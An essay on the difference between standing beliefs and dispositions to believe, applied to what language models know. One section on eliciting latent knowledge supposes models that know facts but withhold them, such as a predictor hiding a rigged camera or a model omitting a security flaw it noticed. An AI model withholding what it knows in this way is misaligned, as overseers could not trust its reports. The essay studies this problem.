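# Dispositional belief and dispositions to believe as accounts of what a neural network knows

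## Standing beliefs, dispositions to believe, and language models

In philosophy, to believe something is to take it to be true. The word applies to mundane matters, such as that one has a head or that there is a mug on the desk, as well as to creeds, and it does not imply doubt or reflection. At any moment a person is thinking about almost none of what they believe, so philosophers distinguish an *occurrent belief*, which is active in thought right now, from a *standing belief*, which a person holds while thinking about something else. Both differ from a *disposition to believe*, where a person does not yet hold the belief but is ready to form it on considering the matter.

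The distinction between standing beliefs and dispositions to believe is hard to apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they will answer almost any question. Some answers may express something the model already held, while others may be formed only in response to the question. Both kinds look the same on the screen, so it is difficult to tell whether a given model already held a given claim.

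### Why the two are easy to confuse

Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous, though the thought rarely crosses his mind. When it does, as when he passes a shop window full of them, he has the belief occurrently. The rest of the time it is a standing belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives this example, along with a picture that many philosophers find natural, in which memory is a warehouse. In this picture, Harry stores a representation, an internal item with the content "plaid ties are hideous". Retrieving the item makes the belief occurrent, and the item remains stored when his mind moves on. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that standing beliefs differ in how accessible they are, and one prompt may bring a belief to mind where another fails.

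A person can be disposed to believe something without yet believing it. "Wednesday" has more letters than "Thursday", nine to eight, but most people have never compared the two words and have no view until they count. Because they can spell both words and count, they are ready to form the belief within a few seconds. The distinction is even plainer in perception. A woman in a windowless office would reliably come to believe that it was raining if she stepped out into the rain, but she does not believe it at her desk.

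"Standing belief" is a safer term than its usual alternative, "dispositional belief", which causes part of the confusion. A disposition is a proneness to do something in the right conditions, as salt is prone to dissolve in water even when it is dry. Harry's belief is dispositional in that sense, because the judgement is prone to surface. But a person who has never compared "Wednesday" with "Thursday" is also prone to acquire a judgement, and "dispositional belief" sounds as if it should cover both cases. Robert Audi, the philosopher whose 1994 paper contrasted dispositional beliefs with dispositions to believe, thought that it should not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers also apply "dispositional" to *tacit* beliefs, which a person would hold without any stored representation of their content, and whose existence is disputed.

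The rest of the confusion comes from a common test, of the sort found in popular reference works, on which someone dispositionally believes that snow is white if they would assert it when asked. Harry passes this test for his ties, and so does the person who had no view about "Wednesday" until the question came up. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses almost the same test to identify tacit belief. In its example, you tacitly believed that Ronald McDonald was never president of the United States before you read the sentence, since you would have agreed if asked. The test therefore doesn't distinguish between a standing belief, a tacit belief (if there are any) and a mere readiness to believe.

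Testing for belief by assent, meaning a yes to a claim or an assertion of it in response to a question, also misses some standing beliefs. A Muscovite who thought in 1937 that Stalin's purges were wrong had excellent reasons not to say so. Assent is evidence of belief, but it cannot by itself show how long the belief has been there.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation on lists of numbers. Its *weights*, often many billions of numbers, determine how it transforms the text it receives. Training sets these weights. In the first and largest stage, a program gives the network a stretch of text, compares the network's prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word) with the token that actually follows, and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have made the right token more probable. Developers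 then usually train the network further on answers that people or automatic checks have rated. After training, the weights stay fixed, even while the model answers questions.

The *activations* are the temporary values that the network computes from its weights for one particular input. Software splits a question into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which combines them with its weights and mixes in information from earlier tokens. A different question produces different activations, but the weights stay the same. Whether weights correspond to standing belief and activations to occurrent belief depends on what counts as a belief in a network.

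One run from input to prediction is a *forward pass*. It ends in a score z for every token in the model's vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a language model gives the token "Paris" a probability of 0.97 after "The capital of France is". The software picks a token, commonly at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again to get the next one. Because of the random draw, the same weights can give different answers to the same question. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.7 and "No" has 0.3, about three runs in ten will produce "No", and someone who asked only once might mistake that answer for the model's settled opinion.

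Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning, often called chain of thought, before the final answer. A single forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can perform. When the model writes an intermediate result into the text, every later pass can use it. So if a conclusion was not represented anywhere in the model before the question, the model can form it either in the written text, where anyone can read it, or in the activations of a single pass, with no sign of it in the output.

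The text in a model's context can also supply information that its weights lack. If a user pastes in a weather report from Oslo, the model can answer questions about this morning's rain there. A model together with the text in its current context is an *instance*, and a company may run thousands of instances on one set of weights at the same time, each with different text. Anyone who asks what "the model" believes therefore has to specify whether they mean the weights or a particular instance.

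Researchers can also examine a model's activations with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from them. To build a probe for truth, a researcher might run the model on a few thousand true and false statements, record the activations h at one layer, and fit a weighted sum w·h + b that is positive for the true statements and negative for the false ones. If the probe also sorts statements that were not in its training data, the activations carry information about which statements are true, or at least about something correlated with truth in those examples. But a model has activations only when it processes an input. To probe for a claim, the researcher normally has to feed the model that claim or something close to it, and processing the claim may itself produce the state that the probe detects. Asking a person about "Wednesday" raises the same difficulty.

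### What a model knows and does not report

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu 2021) imagines an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes camera footage and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Some series of actions would let a thief take the diamond and rig the camera to keep showing it. A predictor that gets the rigged footage right seems to know about the rigging, yet its prediction shows a safe diamond. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a trained model to report what it knows in cases like this, including what its ordinary outputs don't reveal. The obvious method, training the system to answer questions on cases that humans can check, may fail because two different ways of answering would score equally well. The system could translate the predictor's own model of events into words, or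 it could work out what a human watching the footage would believe. The two methods give different answers only when the human is fooled, which is when the answer matters most.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved that no training strategy can guarantee an honest system if it relies on feedback about behaviour and does not favour some equally capable systems over others, even when the feedback in training is never wrong. The result does not rule out methods that look inside the network or favour one kind of solution over another. In practice, according to EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the most common approach is still some variation on asking the model what it thinks. This is risky with a language model, according to *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge (Burns, Ye, et al)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, because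 the statements a model produces and the facts it knows overlap, but neither set necessarily contains the other. The post gives the extreme example of an AI that insists in Danish that it does not speak Danish.

All of this depends on the phrase "what the model knows", which could mean what the model already holds or everything it would say if asked. Christiano and colleagues lean towards the first reading. They admit that they have no formal definition of knowledge, but one informal sign they give is a feature of the model's computation that reliably correlates with the fact in question and helps the model do well at its original task. The model uses knowledge of that kind before anyone asks about it. They also wanted the part of the system that answers questions to share the computation the predictor uses to work out what is going on.

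Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the system's best guess. If the system's own model of the world is A and its observations are o, then the answer y to a question about Y is honest when

Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | o) for every possible value y′.

They then assume that every system makes optimal use of its model of the world, and they set aside differences in mathematical skill or computing power. This simplification is sensible for a theorem about incentives, but it erases the distinction between holding a belief and being ready to form one. A conclusion that would take the system an hour to derive counts as its best guess just as much as one it is using now.

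The distinction between dispositional beliefs and dispositions to believe also matters outside the theorem example. Suppose a model writes a program with a security flaw, then points to the flaw the next day when a reviewer asks whether the program is safe. The model may have had the information while writing the code but left it out of the output. In that case the developers have an elicitation problem and need a way to get such information reported at the time. Or the model may have found the flaw only because the question prompted it to search. Then there was nothing to elicit the day before, and the remedy is to ask for a review sooner.

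### Four test claims

The following four statements make the distinction easier to test. All are true, and a strong current model will probably assent to all of them, so assent does not show which are standing beliefs and which are only dispositions to believe.

- **(A) Paris is the capital of France.** Training text states this over and over, in many languages and in passing as well as outright. If language models have standing beliefs about anything, this is a natural place to look for one.
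- **(B) 112 is not divisible by 3.** A person who knows the rule adds the digits, gets 4, and sees that 3 does not go into 4. Someone else might get there from 3 × 37 = 111, which leaves a remainder of 1. Either way it takes a calculation, if a short one. The fact may still appear somewhere in the training text, in a table of multiples or on a homework page, so nobody can simply assume that a model works it out.
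- **(C) There are fewer than 16,423 planets in the solar system.** This is a variation on an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It seems natural to say that you believe there are fewer than 9 planets, and fewer than 10, and fewer than 11, and so on without end, but a mind that kept a separate representation for each number would need an implausible amount of storage. The claim is obvious to anyone who knows roughly how many planets there are, and probably nobody had any reason to write it down.
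- **(D) The mother of the singer of "Superstition" is Lula Mae Hardaway.** Answering a *two-hop question* means combining two facts that a model may have learned separately: that Stevie Wonder sang "Superstition", and who his mother was. The question comes from *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), which pairs the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" with the one-hop prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If a model really goes by way of Stevie Wonder, then stronger recall of him during the first prompt should bring its completion closer to the completion of the second.

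The claims differ in two respects that are easy to confuse, namely how likely anyone is to have written them down and how much work they take to derive. Almost certainly nobody has written (C) down, but it takes next to no work to derive. (B) takes more, yet some web page may well contain it. (D) could go either way, since a model might have learned both halves without combining them, or might have learned the whole claim from an article about the song.

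To decide whether a model already believes one of these claims, a researcher first needs a criterion that separates holding a belief from being ready to form it. The researcher then needs an account of what belief is and a choice of believer, since the weights and a particular instance may give different results. Asking the model is worthwhile only after these choices, because they determine what a "yes" would be evidence for. The next step is to look for signs that the model worked out the answer in response to the question. The last is to test whether the claim affects what the model does when nobody is asking about it.

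## How to separate holding a belief from being ready to form one

In *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (*Noûs*, 1994), Robert Audi argues that people believe far fewer things than philosophers tend to think. In his view, much of what philosophers count as standing belief is only a readiness to believe.

### Calling up a belief and forming one

In *Epistemology*, Audi (2003) starts from perception by imagining that he is admiring a beautiful rug. The rug is plainly not producing yellow smoke, but he doubts that he must believe this while admiring it. A mind that formed a belief for every visible fact would be cluttered, and he suggests that evolution might explain why our minds don't do this. He makes a similar point about a field of grass in clear view. He had good reason to believe that it contained more than 289 blades, but he came to believe this only when he arbitrarily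 picked that number for a philosophical example.

Memory can also hold the material for a belief that someone has not yet formed. Suppose a bird flies past while Audi is absorbed in a conversation. Later someone asks whether he saw a blue bird, and he says yes. He may have formed the belief only then, by recalling the experience and noticing something in the remembered image. By contrast, when he looks at the crab apple tree on his lawn, he often recalls a belief he already holds, that he has pruned it. He has "a sense of already believing it", and the thought doesn't strike him as a discovery or as something he has just inferred.

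One might object that seeing has to produce beliefs, because otherwise it couldn't guide behaviour, as when a walker sees a log in the path and steps over it. Audi replies that the log matters to what the walker is doing, while the bird had nothing to do with the conversation. If he had been cataloguing the local birds, he would have formed a belief about it. So two people could see the same bird and later give the same answer, though only one of them believed it before being asked.

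### Dispositions to acquire dispositions

Standing beliefs and dispositions to believe show themselves differently, and Byerly (2012), in *Faith as an Epistemic Disposition*, explains two terms from Audi's 1994 paper that help describe the difference. The *realization conditions* of a disposition are the circumstances that bring it out, and its *constitutive manifestations* are the kinds of behaviour that show it. For a fragile glass, the conditions involve a certain amount of pressure and the manifestations involve shattering. Both are part of what fragility is, since a disposition unrelated to breaking would be a different disposition. Byerly then describes dispositions whose manifestation is a belief. For example, someone who believes p, and believes that if p then q, tends to come to believe q.

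The manifestations of a belief are much more varied. As Schwitzgebel recounts in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), Gilbert Ryle held in 1949 that beliefs are "multi-track" dispositions, or tendencies to do many kinds of thing. Someone who believes the ice is dangerously thin is quick to tell others so and agrees with anyone who says the same. H. H. Price, in his Gifford lecture on inference and assent, added hope, fear, doubt, surprise and drawing conclusions, and admitted that the collection was a "pretty miscellaneous lot".

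Harry's belief that plaid ties are hideous can show itself when he winces at a shop window, returns a present or answers a question. A person's readiness to believe that "Wednesday" has more letters than "Thursday" instead shows itself when the person compares the words and forms the belief, which then has manifestations of its own.

The difference between holding a belief and being ready to form one has a close parallel in magnetism. An iron nail stroked repeatedly in one direction with a magnet becomes a weak magnet and can pick up iron filings. Before the stroking, it was not magnetic but was disposed to become so, unlike a copper nail. Being magnetic is itself a disposition, because a magnet alone in a drawer attracts nothing but would attract filings if there were any. The untreated nail therefore has a disposition to acquire a disposition, which does not make it magnetic already.

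The nail also shows how a test can go wrong. Suppose someone holds a strong magnet next to a nail from the drawer to find out whether the nail is already a magnet. The nail jumps to the magnet, but an untreated nail would do the same, because the strong magnet temporarily magnetises it. Holding the nail over filings, with no other magnet nearby, is a much better test. Asking people whether they believe something often has the same problem as using the strong magnet, because the question can lead them to form the belief.

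In *Doxastic Dispositions*, Paterson (2018) defends Audi's distinction between believing something and being disposed to believe it. The philosopher William Lycan had supposed that his wife Mary believed she was less than eighteen feet tall. Paterson, following Audi, says that she was only disposed to believe it. One objection is that if a belief is a disposition, and Mary would say yes when asked, she must already have the disposition. Paterson replies that she is only disposed to *gain* it, and that the question has to change her before she has it. Paterson compares her to glasses that darken in sunlight, which do not reflect light indoors as they will outside, because sunlight has to change them first.

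### Whether the question reveals the belief or produces it

This suggests a practical criterion, which is whether the question reveals a state the person was already in or produces that state. Price noticed both possibilities. When someone consciously draws a conclusion q from a premise p, the assent to q is "the initiation of a new" belief, not a sign of one already in place. At other times a person considers a proposition, finds that they assent to it, and thereby shows a belief they already held. Price called such an assent quite strong evidence of belief.

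The criterion has to specify times because it concerns what was already in place. In his introductory lecture on the dispositional analysis, Price warned against thinking of dispositions as permanent. Sealing wax is adhesive while someone holds it in a candle flame and for perhaps ten seconds afterwards. Some beliefs are nearly as brief, such as a motorist's belief that there is water on the road ahead, which lasts until the motorist recognises a mirage. Let t₀ be the moment just before a question and t₁ the moment just after the answer. The person has the belief at both times if the question reveals it, but only at t₁ if the question produces it. Since the person believes the claim at t₁ in both cases, a researcher needs evidence about t₀ to distinguish them.

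For an ordinary educated adult, the four test claims give different results. Asking whether Paris is the capital of France (A) almost certainly reveals a belief the person already holds. Few people have ever wondered whether 112 is divisible by 3 (B), so the question usually produces a belief. Asking about the singer's mother (D) also produces a belief in someone who knows that Stevie Wonder sang "Superstition" and knows his mother's name but has never connected the two, though a keen fan may have held that belief for years. The claim that there are fewer than 16,423 planets in the solar system (C) is harder to classify. Audi's treatment of the grass suggests that the question produces the belief, but many philosophers would say that people believed it all along.

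A researcher gets only one clean attempt with a person. Someone who has counted the letters in "Wednesday" may go on believing the result, so a second question may reveal a belief that the first one produced. A language model with fixed weights is easier to test repeatedly. What it works out in one conversation stays in the text of that conversation, so a new instance without that text is in the same position as the old one was before the question.

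The researcher could ask people whether they already believed it, and their answers would be some evidence. Audi has a sense of already believing that he pruned the tree, and most people could say that the comparison of "Wednesday" with "Thursday" was new to them. But Price pointed out that if beliefs are dispositions, people cannot observe their own beliefs directly. They have to learn about them from how they act and feel, much as they learn that they are timid. A sense of having believed something before is part of that evidence, and it can be wrong.

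### What a belief explains before anyone asks

What the person was doing at t₀ is better evidence of what they believed then. Frise (2018), in *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs*, cites Audi's 1994 paper among several works for the view that we should credit people with beliefs because beliefs help to explain their experience and behaviour. When your phone rings, you reach into your pocket partly because you believe the phone is there, even though nobody asked you where it was. In Paterson's example, Katy knocks a glass from a cupboard and catches it before she has had time to think. Her belief that the glass was precious affected what her hand did without crossing her mind.

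The same reasoning counts against crediting people with a belief whenever they answer quickly. In a passage that Paterson quotes, Audi concedes that an earlier belief is "the readiest explanation of our spontaneous answers" but denies that it is the best one. People can form some beliefs quickly and with almost no effort. Mary's rough knowledge of her height and her ability to compare two numbers are enough to explain why she says at once that she is under eighteen feet tall. Her knowledge of her height also explains why she doesn't duck in doorways, so an additional belief about eighteen feet would explain nothing more. If she had once worried about growing to eighteen feet, looked it up and stopped worrying, the additional belief would explain why she stopped.

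This argument is persuasive about Mary, but it does not settle every case. Price believes a colleague went to New York the day before yesterday, and he is surprised to meet him in Oxford this evening. He had never consciously concluded that the colleague was unlikely to be back. Price thought that beliefs tend to spread to their consequences, so the conclusion here "drew itself". If so, he may have had a standing belief that the colleague was still away, which would explain his surprise. But the surprise could also come directly from his belief about the trip and a rough idea of how long such trips take. Both explanations predict the same surprise, and simplicity is only a weak reason to choose between them.

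### If memory rebuilds what it returns

Frise argues that memory is "somewhat like a storehouse, but more like a factory", which casts doubt on the natural idea that a standing belief is an item in storage. He counts Audi among the many philosophers who have treated memory as a storehouse, and says that contemporary psychologists almost universally reject that picture.

He describes changes at three stages. When information enters memory, an unconscious process discards much of it, keeps the gist and fits it to what the person already knows. This process may also extend the edges of a remembered scene or change the viewpoint. As the information passes into long-term memory, the brain adds content about its general features. Retrieval then changes it again. Details from a leading question can enter a witness's recollection, and people who study a list of words on one theme are more likely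 to recall wrongly that the word for the theme was on the list.

This is a problem for representationalism, the view that believing something requires an internal representation of it that plays the right role. Frise's first argument is that memory usually keeps fragments, or other representations from which a person can later construct the content. A potential to represent something is not a representation of it, so the stored belief that the theory requires is missing.

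Frise's second argument concerns endorsement. Someone who only imagined beer in the fridge may store the same representation as someone who saw it. According to Frise, the difference emerges only at retrieval, when the brain uses the amount of detail and other cues to judge whether the content came from experience or imagination, and a further process determines how confident the person feels. Counting a stored representation as a belief because it would guide action in the right circumstances would mean that people believe everything they have ever imagined, since in the right circumstances they also mistake imagined things for things that happened. Frise concludes that, if representationalism is true, there are no stored beliefs, only active ones that people form when they need them. Other philosophers have reached a similar conclusion by a different route. Palermos, in *Epistemic Presentism*,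 considers the view that people believe things only in the present, partly to avoid saying that they know the contents of a trusted website before they look at it.

If this is right, a criterion that depends on storage fails completely, because every question would produce a belief rather than reveal a stored one. Harry's opinion of plaid ties would be formed when he was asked about them, just as the comparison of "Wednesday" with "Thursday" is formed when the question comes up.

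The first argument seems weaker than that. Much of Frise's evidence concerns scenes, episodes and lists of words, which have plenty of detail to lose. The belief that your phone is in your pocket is already a gist, and it can survive even if you forget nearly everything else about putting the phone there. Frise also allows that some well-memorised facts may persist unchanged, though he thinks it would be odder for those to be our only stored beliefs than for us to have none. But a researcher who wants to know about one particular claim can accept that oddity, and "Paris is the capital of France" is as likely as any claim to be one of those facts. The argument about endorsement is harder to answer, because even a perfectly preserved sentence would not show that the person had accepted it.

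It is tempting to loosen the idea of storage, so that people store whatever they could rebuild. Frise rejects this, for a reason that matters here. Memory also enables people to think of things that have never occurred to them, and it would be absurd to count those as beliefs already. His own proposal is a derivative kind of belief, which he calls D-belief. A person D-believes p when three conditions hold:

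1. the person is disposed to believe p;
2. the person is disposed to believe that they believed p before;
3. the person is not disposed to believe that their most recent attitude to p was something other than belief.

Harry meets all three conditions for his ties. Someone who has never compared the two weekdays meets the first but not the second. Frise's example is a train passenger who has woken from a nap and not yet opened his eyes. He only has to open his eyes to form beliefs about the landscape's details, but he is not disposed to think he had those beliefs before, so he does not D-believe them.

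So Frise denies that there are stored beliefs but still draws the line between holding a belief and being ready to form one in nearly the usual place. But his own evidence exposes a weakness in his three conditions. The person who wrongly recalls the theme word could meet all three without having believed, before the test, that the word was on the list. This is possible because the conditions depend on how a belief will seem to the person when it comes to mind, while the criterion concerns what was true beforehand.

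### If a belief is a pattern of dispositions

Dispositionalists have less reason to worry about how memory works because, in their view, believing something is having a broad pattern of dispositions to act, reason and react as if it were true. To show the view's appeal, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of Rudolfo, an alien who arrives on Earth and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, even if nobody knows what is inside his head. Frise accepts that on this view people do have many standing beliefs. If you reliably reach for the right pocket to get your phone and feel confident that it's there, then on this view you believed it was there all along, even if your memory rebuilds the location each time.

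A researcher can keep the criterion in a different form by asking which dispositions were in place at t₀, instead of looking for a stored item. A person who has never compared "Wednesday" with "Thursday" might not object if a friend remarked that the words were equally long. They would not be surprised to read it, and they would not rely on the right answer when filling in a crossword. Until they count the letters, they lack many of the dispositions that make up the belief that "Wednesday" is longer.

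But Mary would laugh if a tailor wrote down her height as nineteen feet, object if anyone said it seriously, and bet against it at any odds. A dispositionalist can reply to Audi that a full enough set of dispositions *is* the belief, so Mary has no further state to acquire. Paterson, who defends a dispositional account of belief himself, still thinks she has to acquire one, and offers the darkening glasses to show how that is possible. The comparison is not quite fair, because anyone can see that the glasses are clear indoors. For Mary, we would need an equally independent way to see that she lacks the belief before a question or a tailor's mistake brings up the subject.

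According to Frise, dispositionalists keep the pattern from growing too large by excluding dispositions that depend on getting new information through the senses. This handles the cases of the train passenger and the woman in the windowless office, but not the case of 112, since a person can work out the remainder with their eyes closed.

Representationalists think that a difference inside the mind would settle such cases. In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) take talk of storage literally and distinguish representations a person has stored from those the person could infer from them. Other things being equal, inference takes longer than activating a stored representation. They therefore predict that someone who has stored the belief that there are eight planets, but not the belief that there are fewer than 127, will judge the statement about eight planets faster.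 Such a timing difference would serve the same purpose as looking at the glasses indoors. But "other things being equal" is a demanding condition, because people can be slow to recall a fact and quick to make a familiar inference.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue against Eric Schwitzgebel, who holds that to believe something is to match, closely enough, the set of dispositions we associate with believing it. He thinks this account handles in-between cases, such as a driver who gets an email saying that a bridge will be closed, sets off for the bridge anyway, and remembers the email only on approaching it. Schwitzgebel says that the driver partly matched the pattern for believing the bridge was closed, and that there is no deeper fact to find. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that there is a deeper fact, which is that the driver had stored the belief but failed to access it. Access comes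 in degrees, as when a person who can no longer recall a name may still recognise it in a list.

They add that the mind keeps beliefs in separate fragments. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran north to south, that the railroad ran east to west, and that the two were parallel. Any two of these beliefs rule out the third, but he held all three because he did not consider them together. His case qualifies Price's idea that beliefs spread to their consequences, since people draw some obvious consequences only when something prompts them to.

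Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, also reject Schwitzgebel's account. They describe it as the older dispositionalism, adjusted to count feelings and thoughts as manifestations along with behaviour, and to require a match with a stereotype rather than a strict list. They dispute the advantage Schwitzgebel claims for it over representationalism.

None of this fully answers Frise. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that representationalism has no commitments about how the mind organises its storage, which is a good reply to anyone who thinks all beliefs are stored together. But Frise's complaint is that what memory stores has no settled content and isn't marked as accepted, and dividing the store into fragments fixes neither problem. A representationalist would have to show that some representations keep a stable enough content between uses and are already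 set to function as beliefs. This seems more likely to succeed for familiar facts than for memories of particular events.

### Whether a blurred boundary matters

Everyone in this dispute has to accept some vagueness. Audi says that "seeing" and "believing" are imprecise words, and that there may be no clearly correct answer to whether he could see the passing bird without forming a belief about it. Dispositions also come in degrees. A nail stroked twice with a magnet is slightly magnetic, and no particular stroke made it a magnet, but we can still tell whether most nails are magnets by checking whether they attract iron filings.

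Vagueness would defeat the distinction only if it erased the difference between clear cases, such as Harry's view of plaid ties and the view someone forms by counting the letters in "Wednesday". Frise comes closest to showing this, but even he needs a way to tell the two apart. They differ in how each person was disposed to act before being asked. Harry was already prone to wince at plaid ties in a shop window, whereas the number of letters in "Wednesday" had little bearing on what the other person was prone to do.

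A researcher who applies the criterion should therefore report what was in place at t₀, and how much of it, rather than just yes or no. For many claims, the rival accounts of belief will then agree. They disagree most about claims like (C), which are so obvious that people act as if they were true without having thought of them. A dispositionalist can point to the surprise anyone would feel at a report of twenty thousand planets, but a representationalist who requires a stored representation of each belief will find nothing in memory about the number 16,423.

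## Whether people believe things they have never thought of

Someone who knows that there are eight planets will agree at once that there are fewer than 9, fewer than 10 and fewer than 16,423. We would naturally say that this person already believed all of it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a similar example in 1978, which Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum quote: zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats. Dennett thought this would not be news to his audience, but guessed that it had not occurred to any of them until he mentioned it.

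Things that people seem to believe but have never thought of are hard for representationalism to explain, because nobody could store each of them separately. Representationalists usually reply that people believe some things tacitly, without having stored them, but they then have to say which things.

### A billion beliefs about beer

The planets example relies on there always being a larger number to put into the sentence. But nobody could take in a number that would need a lifetime to read aloud, so it is doubtful that anyone believes there are fewer planets than that. The problem also arises without such numbers. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, an excerpt from his chapter for a 2026 Oxford volume, gets a huge number of beliefs from ordinary descriptions.

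Cynthia believes that there are a few beers in her fridge. She also seems to believe that the fridge door holds three or more Lucky Lagers, that the kitchen contains some cheap beer, and that about four bottles are in their usual place. She would readily agree to any of these, and it would surprise her to learn that one was false. The descriptions vary in location, price, brand, number, type of container and so on. Suppose there are nine such variables with ten independent values each. Picking one value for every variable gives

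10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10⁹,

or a billion beliefs about the beer. If Cynthia stored one a second, day and night, she would need nearly 32 years. Schwitzgebel says it would be shocking if she had stored even 1% of them, because that would mean ten million representations for one minor set of facts.

He chose nine variables and ten values for convenience, and ten seems generous for a variable such as price. But even five values each would give 5⁹ combinations, almost two million, and Cynthia presumably knows about the milk too, which would add more.

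### Stored beliefs and what follows from them

The standard answer is that Cynthia stores a few *core* beliefs and can work out the rest. Suppose she has stored the belief that four bottles of Lucky Lager are in the fridge door. It follows that there are fewer than five bottles of it there, fewer than six, and so on. She also knows that Lucky Lager is a cheap beer and that whatever is in the door is in the fridge, so it follows that there is cheap beer in the fridge. On this account, she tacitly believes whatever follows quickly and easily from what she has stored, a test known as *swift derivability*.

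Its early defenders put it in different ways. Hartry Field's "Mental Representation" (1978) appealed to the obvious consequences of what a person explicitly represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the version about swiftness to Dennett's *Brainstorms* (1978) and *The Intentional Stance* (1987). William Lycan, who credited his wife with believing that she was under eighteen feet tall, took up the question in "Tacit Belief" (1986). The encyclopedia cites both Field and Lycan on the point that swiftness comes in degrees.

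In his 1987 book, Dennett called the beliefs that a person has not stored "virtual". *A Defense of Intentional Realism* (Klempner, 1997) quotes his suspicion that the elements the brain does store may not be beliefs. He said that if you listed a thousand of your most typical beliefs, all of them could turn out to be virtual. The brain would then generate even "Paris is the capital of France" from some other kind of data, much as Frise thinks memory reconstructs what a person remembers.

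Even setting aside Dennett's suspicion, the standard answer concedes a lot. Representationalists tend to say that someone who believes p normally has a stored representation of p. If Cynthia has stored only a handful of her billion beliefs, this is true of very few of them. Representationalism can survive that, since every tacit belief would still depend on some stored representation. But derivability then has to determine nearly everything a person believes, so it is important that it picks out the right things.

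### Why 112 is a problem

Anyone who can add and knows the digit rule for divisibility by 3 can work out in a second or two, from what they have already stored, that 112 is not divisible by 3. By the test of swift derivability, they believed this before they worked it out.

Schwitzgebel thinks that this is clearly the wrong result, unless the person often thinks about which numbers divide which. Before doing the calculation, the person was only disposed to believe the answer, which Audi distinguishes from believing it. There are 900 three-digit numbers, of which 300 are divisible by 3 and 600 are not, so by the same reasoning a person who knows the rule would have 900 tacit beliefs about which ones are divisible. Yet if you showed them a page of these numbers with a few in the wrong column, they would have to do the sums to find the mistakes.

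One defence is to set a stricter limit on how long the derivation can take. Seeing that 8 is smaller than 16,423 takes less time than adding three digits, so perhaps the limit falls between the two, though it will be blurred wherever it falls. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the line between stored and tacit beliefs may be sharp, because a representation is either stored or not, but there is no sharp line between what someone tacitly believes and what they could merely derive.

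Belief is a vague notion, so a vague limit would be tolerable. The more serious problem is that speed seems to be the wrong test of belief. People who are good at mental arithmetic can answer thousands of questions as fast as others can compare 8 with 16,423. It would be odd to describe this skill as thousands of extra beliefs that they lose whenever they are tired.

In other cases the time limit doesn't matter. Schwitzgebel once asked whether someone who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are −i²e⁰√64 of them. The expression equals 8, since −i² and e⁰ both equal 1 and the square root of 64 is 8. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that someone who lacks the relevant concept could not judge the claim, however long they had, without first learning it. So a belief should be derivable from concepts the person already has. This restriction is sensible, but it doesn't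 help with the case of 112, because most adults have had the concept of division since childhood.

The test may also leave out things that people do believe. Everyone seems to believe that trees do not light up like fireflies. The philosopher Ned Block suggested, as a first approximation, that such a belief "naturally and easily follows from" explicit ones. Klempner asks which explicit beliefs those could be, since hardly anyone has stored even "Trees don't radiate light." She instead credits her mother with the belief because of how her mother would behave. If asked whether trees light up, her mother would say no and wonder what the question was about. Similarly, if Klempner ran a scavenger hunt with a prize for things that light up like fireflies, nobody would bring her a tree.

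A representationalist could answer that people derive the claim from a large body of knowledge about trees, even though no single premise implies it. That may well be true, but it makes "derivable" so loose that it is hard to say what the test would exclude.

### When stored beliefs conflict

Swift derivability has a stranger consequence for people whose beliefs conflict. In standard logic, everything follows from a contradiction. David Lewis believed that Nassau Street was parallel to the railroad, but the compass directions in which he believed they ran were roughly at right angles. From these beliefs he could have argued as follows:

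1. Nassau Street is parallel to the railroad. (He believes this.)
2. Nassau Street is not parallel to the railroad. (This follows from the two directions.)
3. Either Nassau Street is parallel to the railroad or zebras wear overcoats. (This follows from 1.)
4. Zebras wear overcoats. (This follows from 2 and 3.)

Each step is valid and the argument is short. The same steps would lead to any other conclusion, so by the test Lewis tacitly believed everything. Almost everyone has some conflicting beliefs, so by the same test almost everyone tacitly believes everything.

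Lewis's own explanation, that his beliefs were in separate fragments, could avoid the contradiction. Drayson explains in *The fragmented mind* that if Lewis's three beliefs were never all active at once, the contradiction did not follow at any time. But Drayson points out that timing does not explain every case. In some optical illusions, a person's visual system seems to process the image as if light were coming from above, while the person correctly says that it is coming from below. Some philosophers therefore tie beliefs to purposes as well as times, so that someone could believe one thing for the purpose of seeing and another for conversation.

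A defender of swift derivability could borrow this idea and require all the premises to lie in one fragment. A simpler reply is to count only the inferences that a person would make. People who notice that they are confused about a street look at a map rather than drawing conclusions about zebras. This seems to solve the contradiction problem. It does not help with 112, though, because people do add the digits when someone asks them about it.

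### Whether an experiment could find the difference

Even if some version of the test survives, the theory still requires a fact about which beliefs Cynthia has stored and which are tacit. She may have stored "there's beer in the fridge" and left "there's Lucky Lager in the fridge" tacit, or the other way round, or she may have stored both or neither. Schwitzgebel objects that nothing in cognitive science supports such a sharp division, and that it is hard to see how anyone could realistically test for one.

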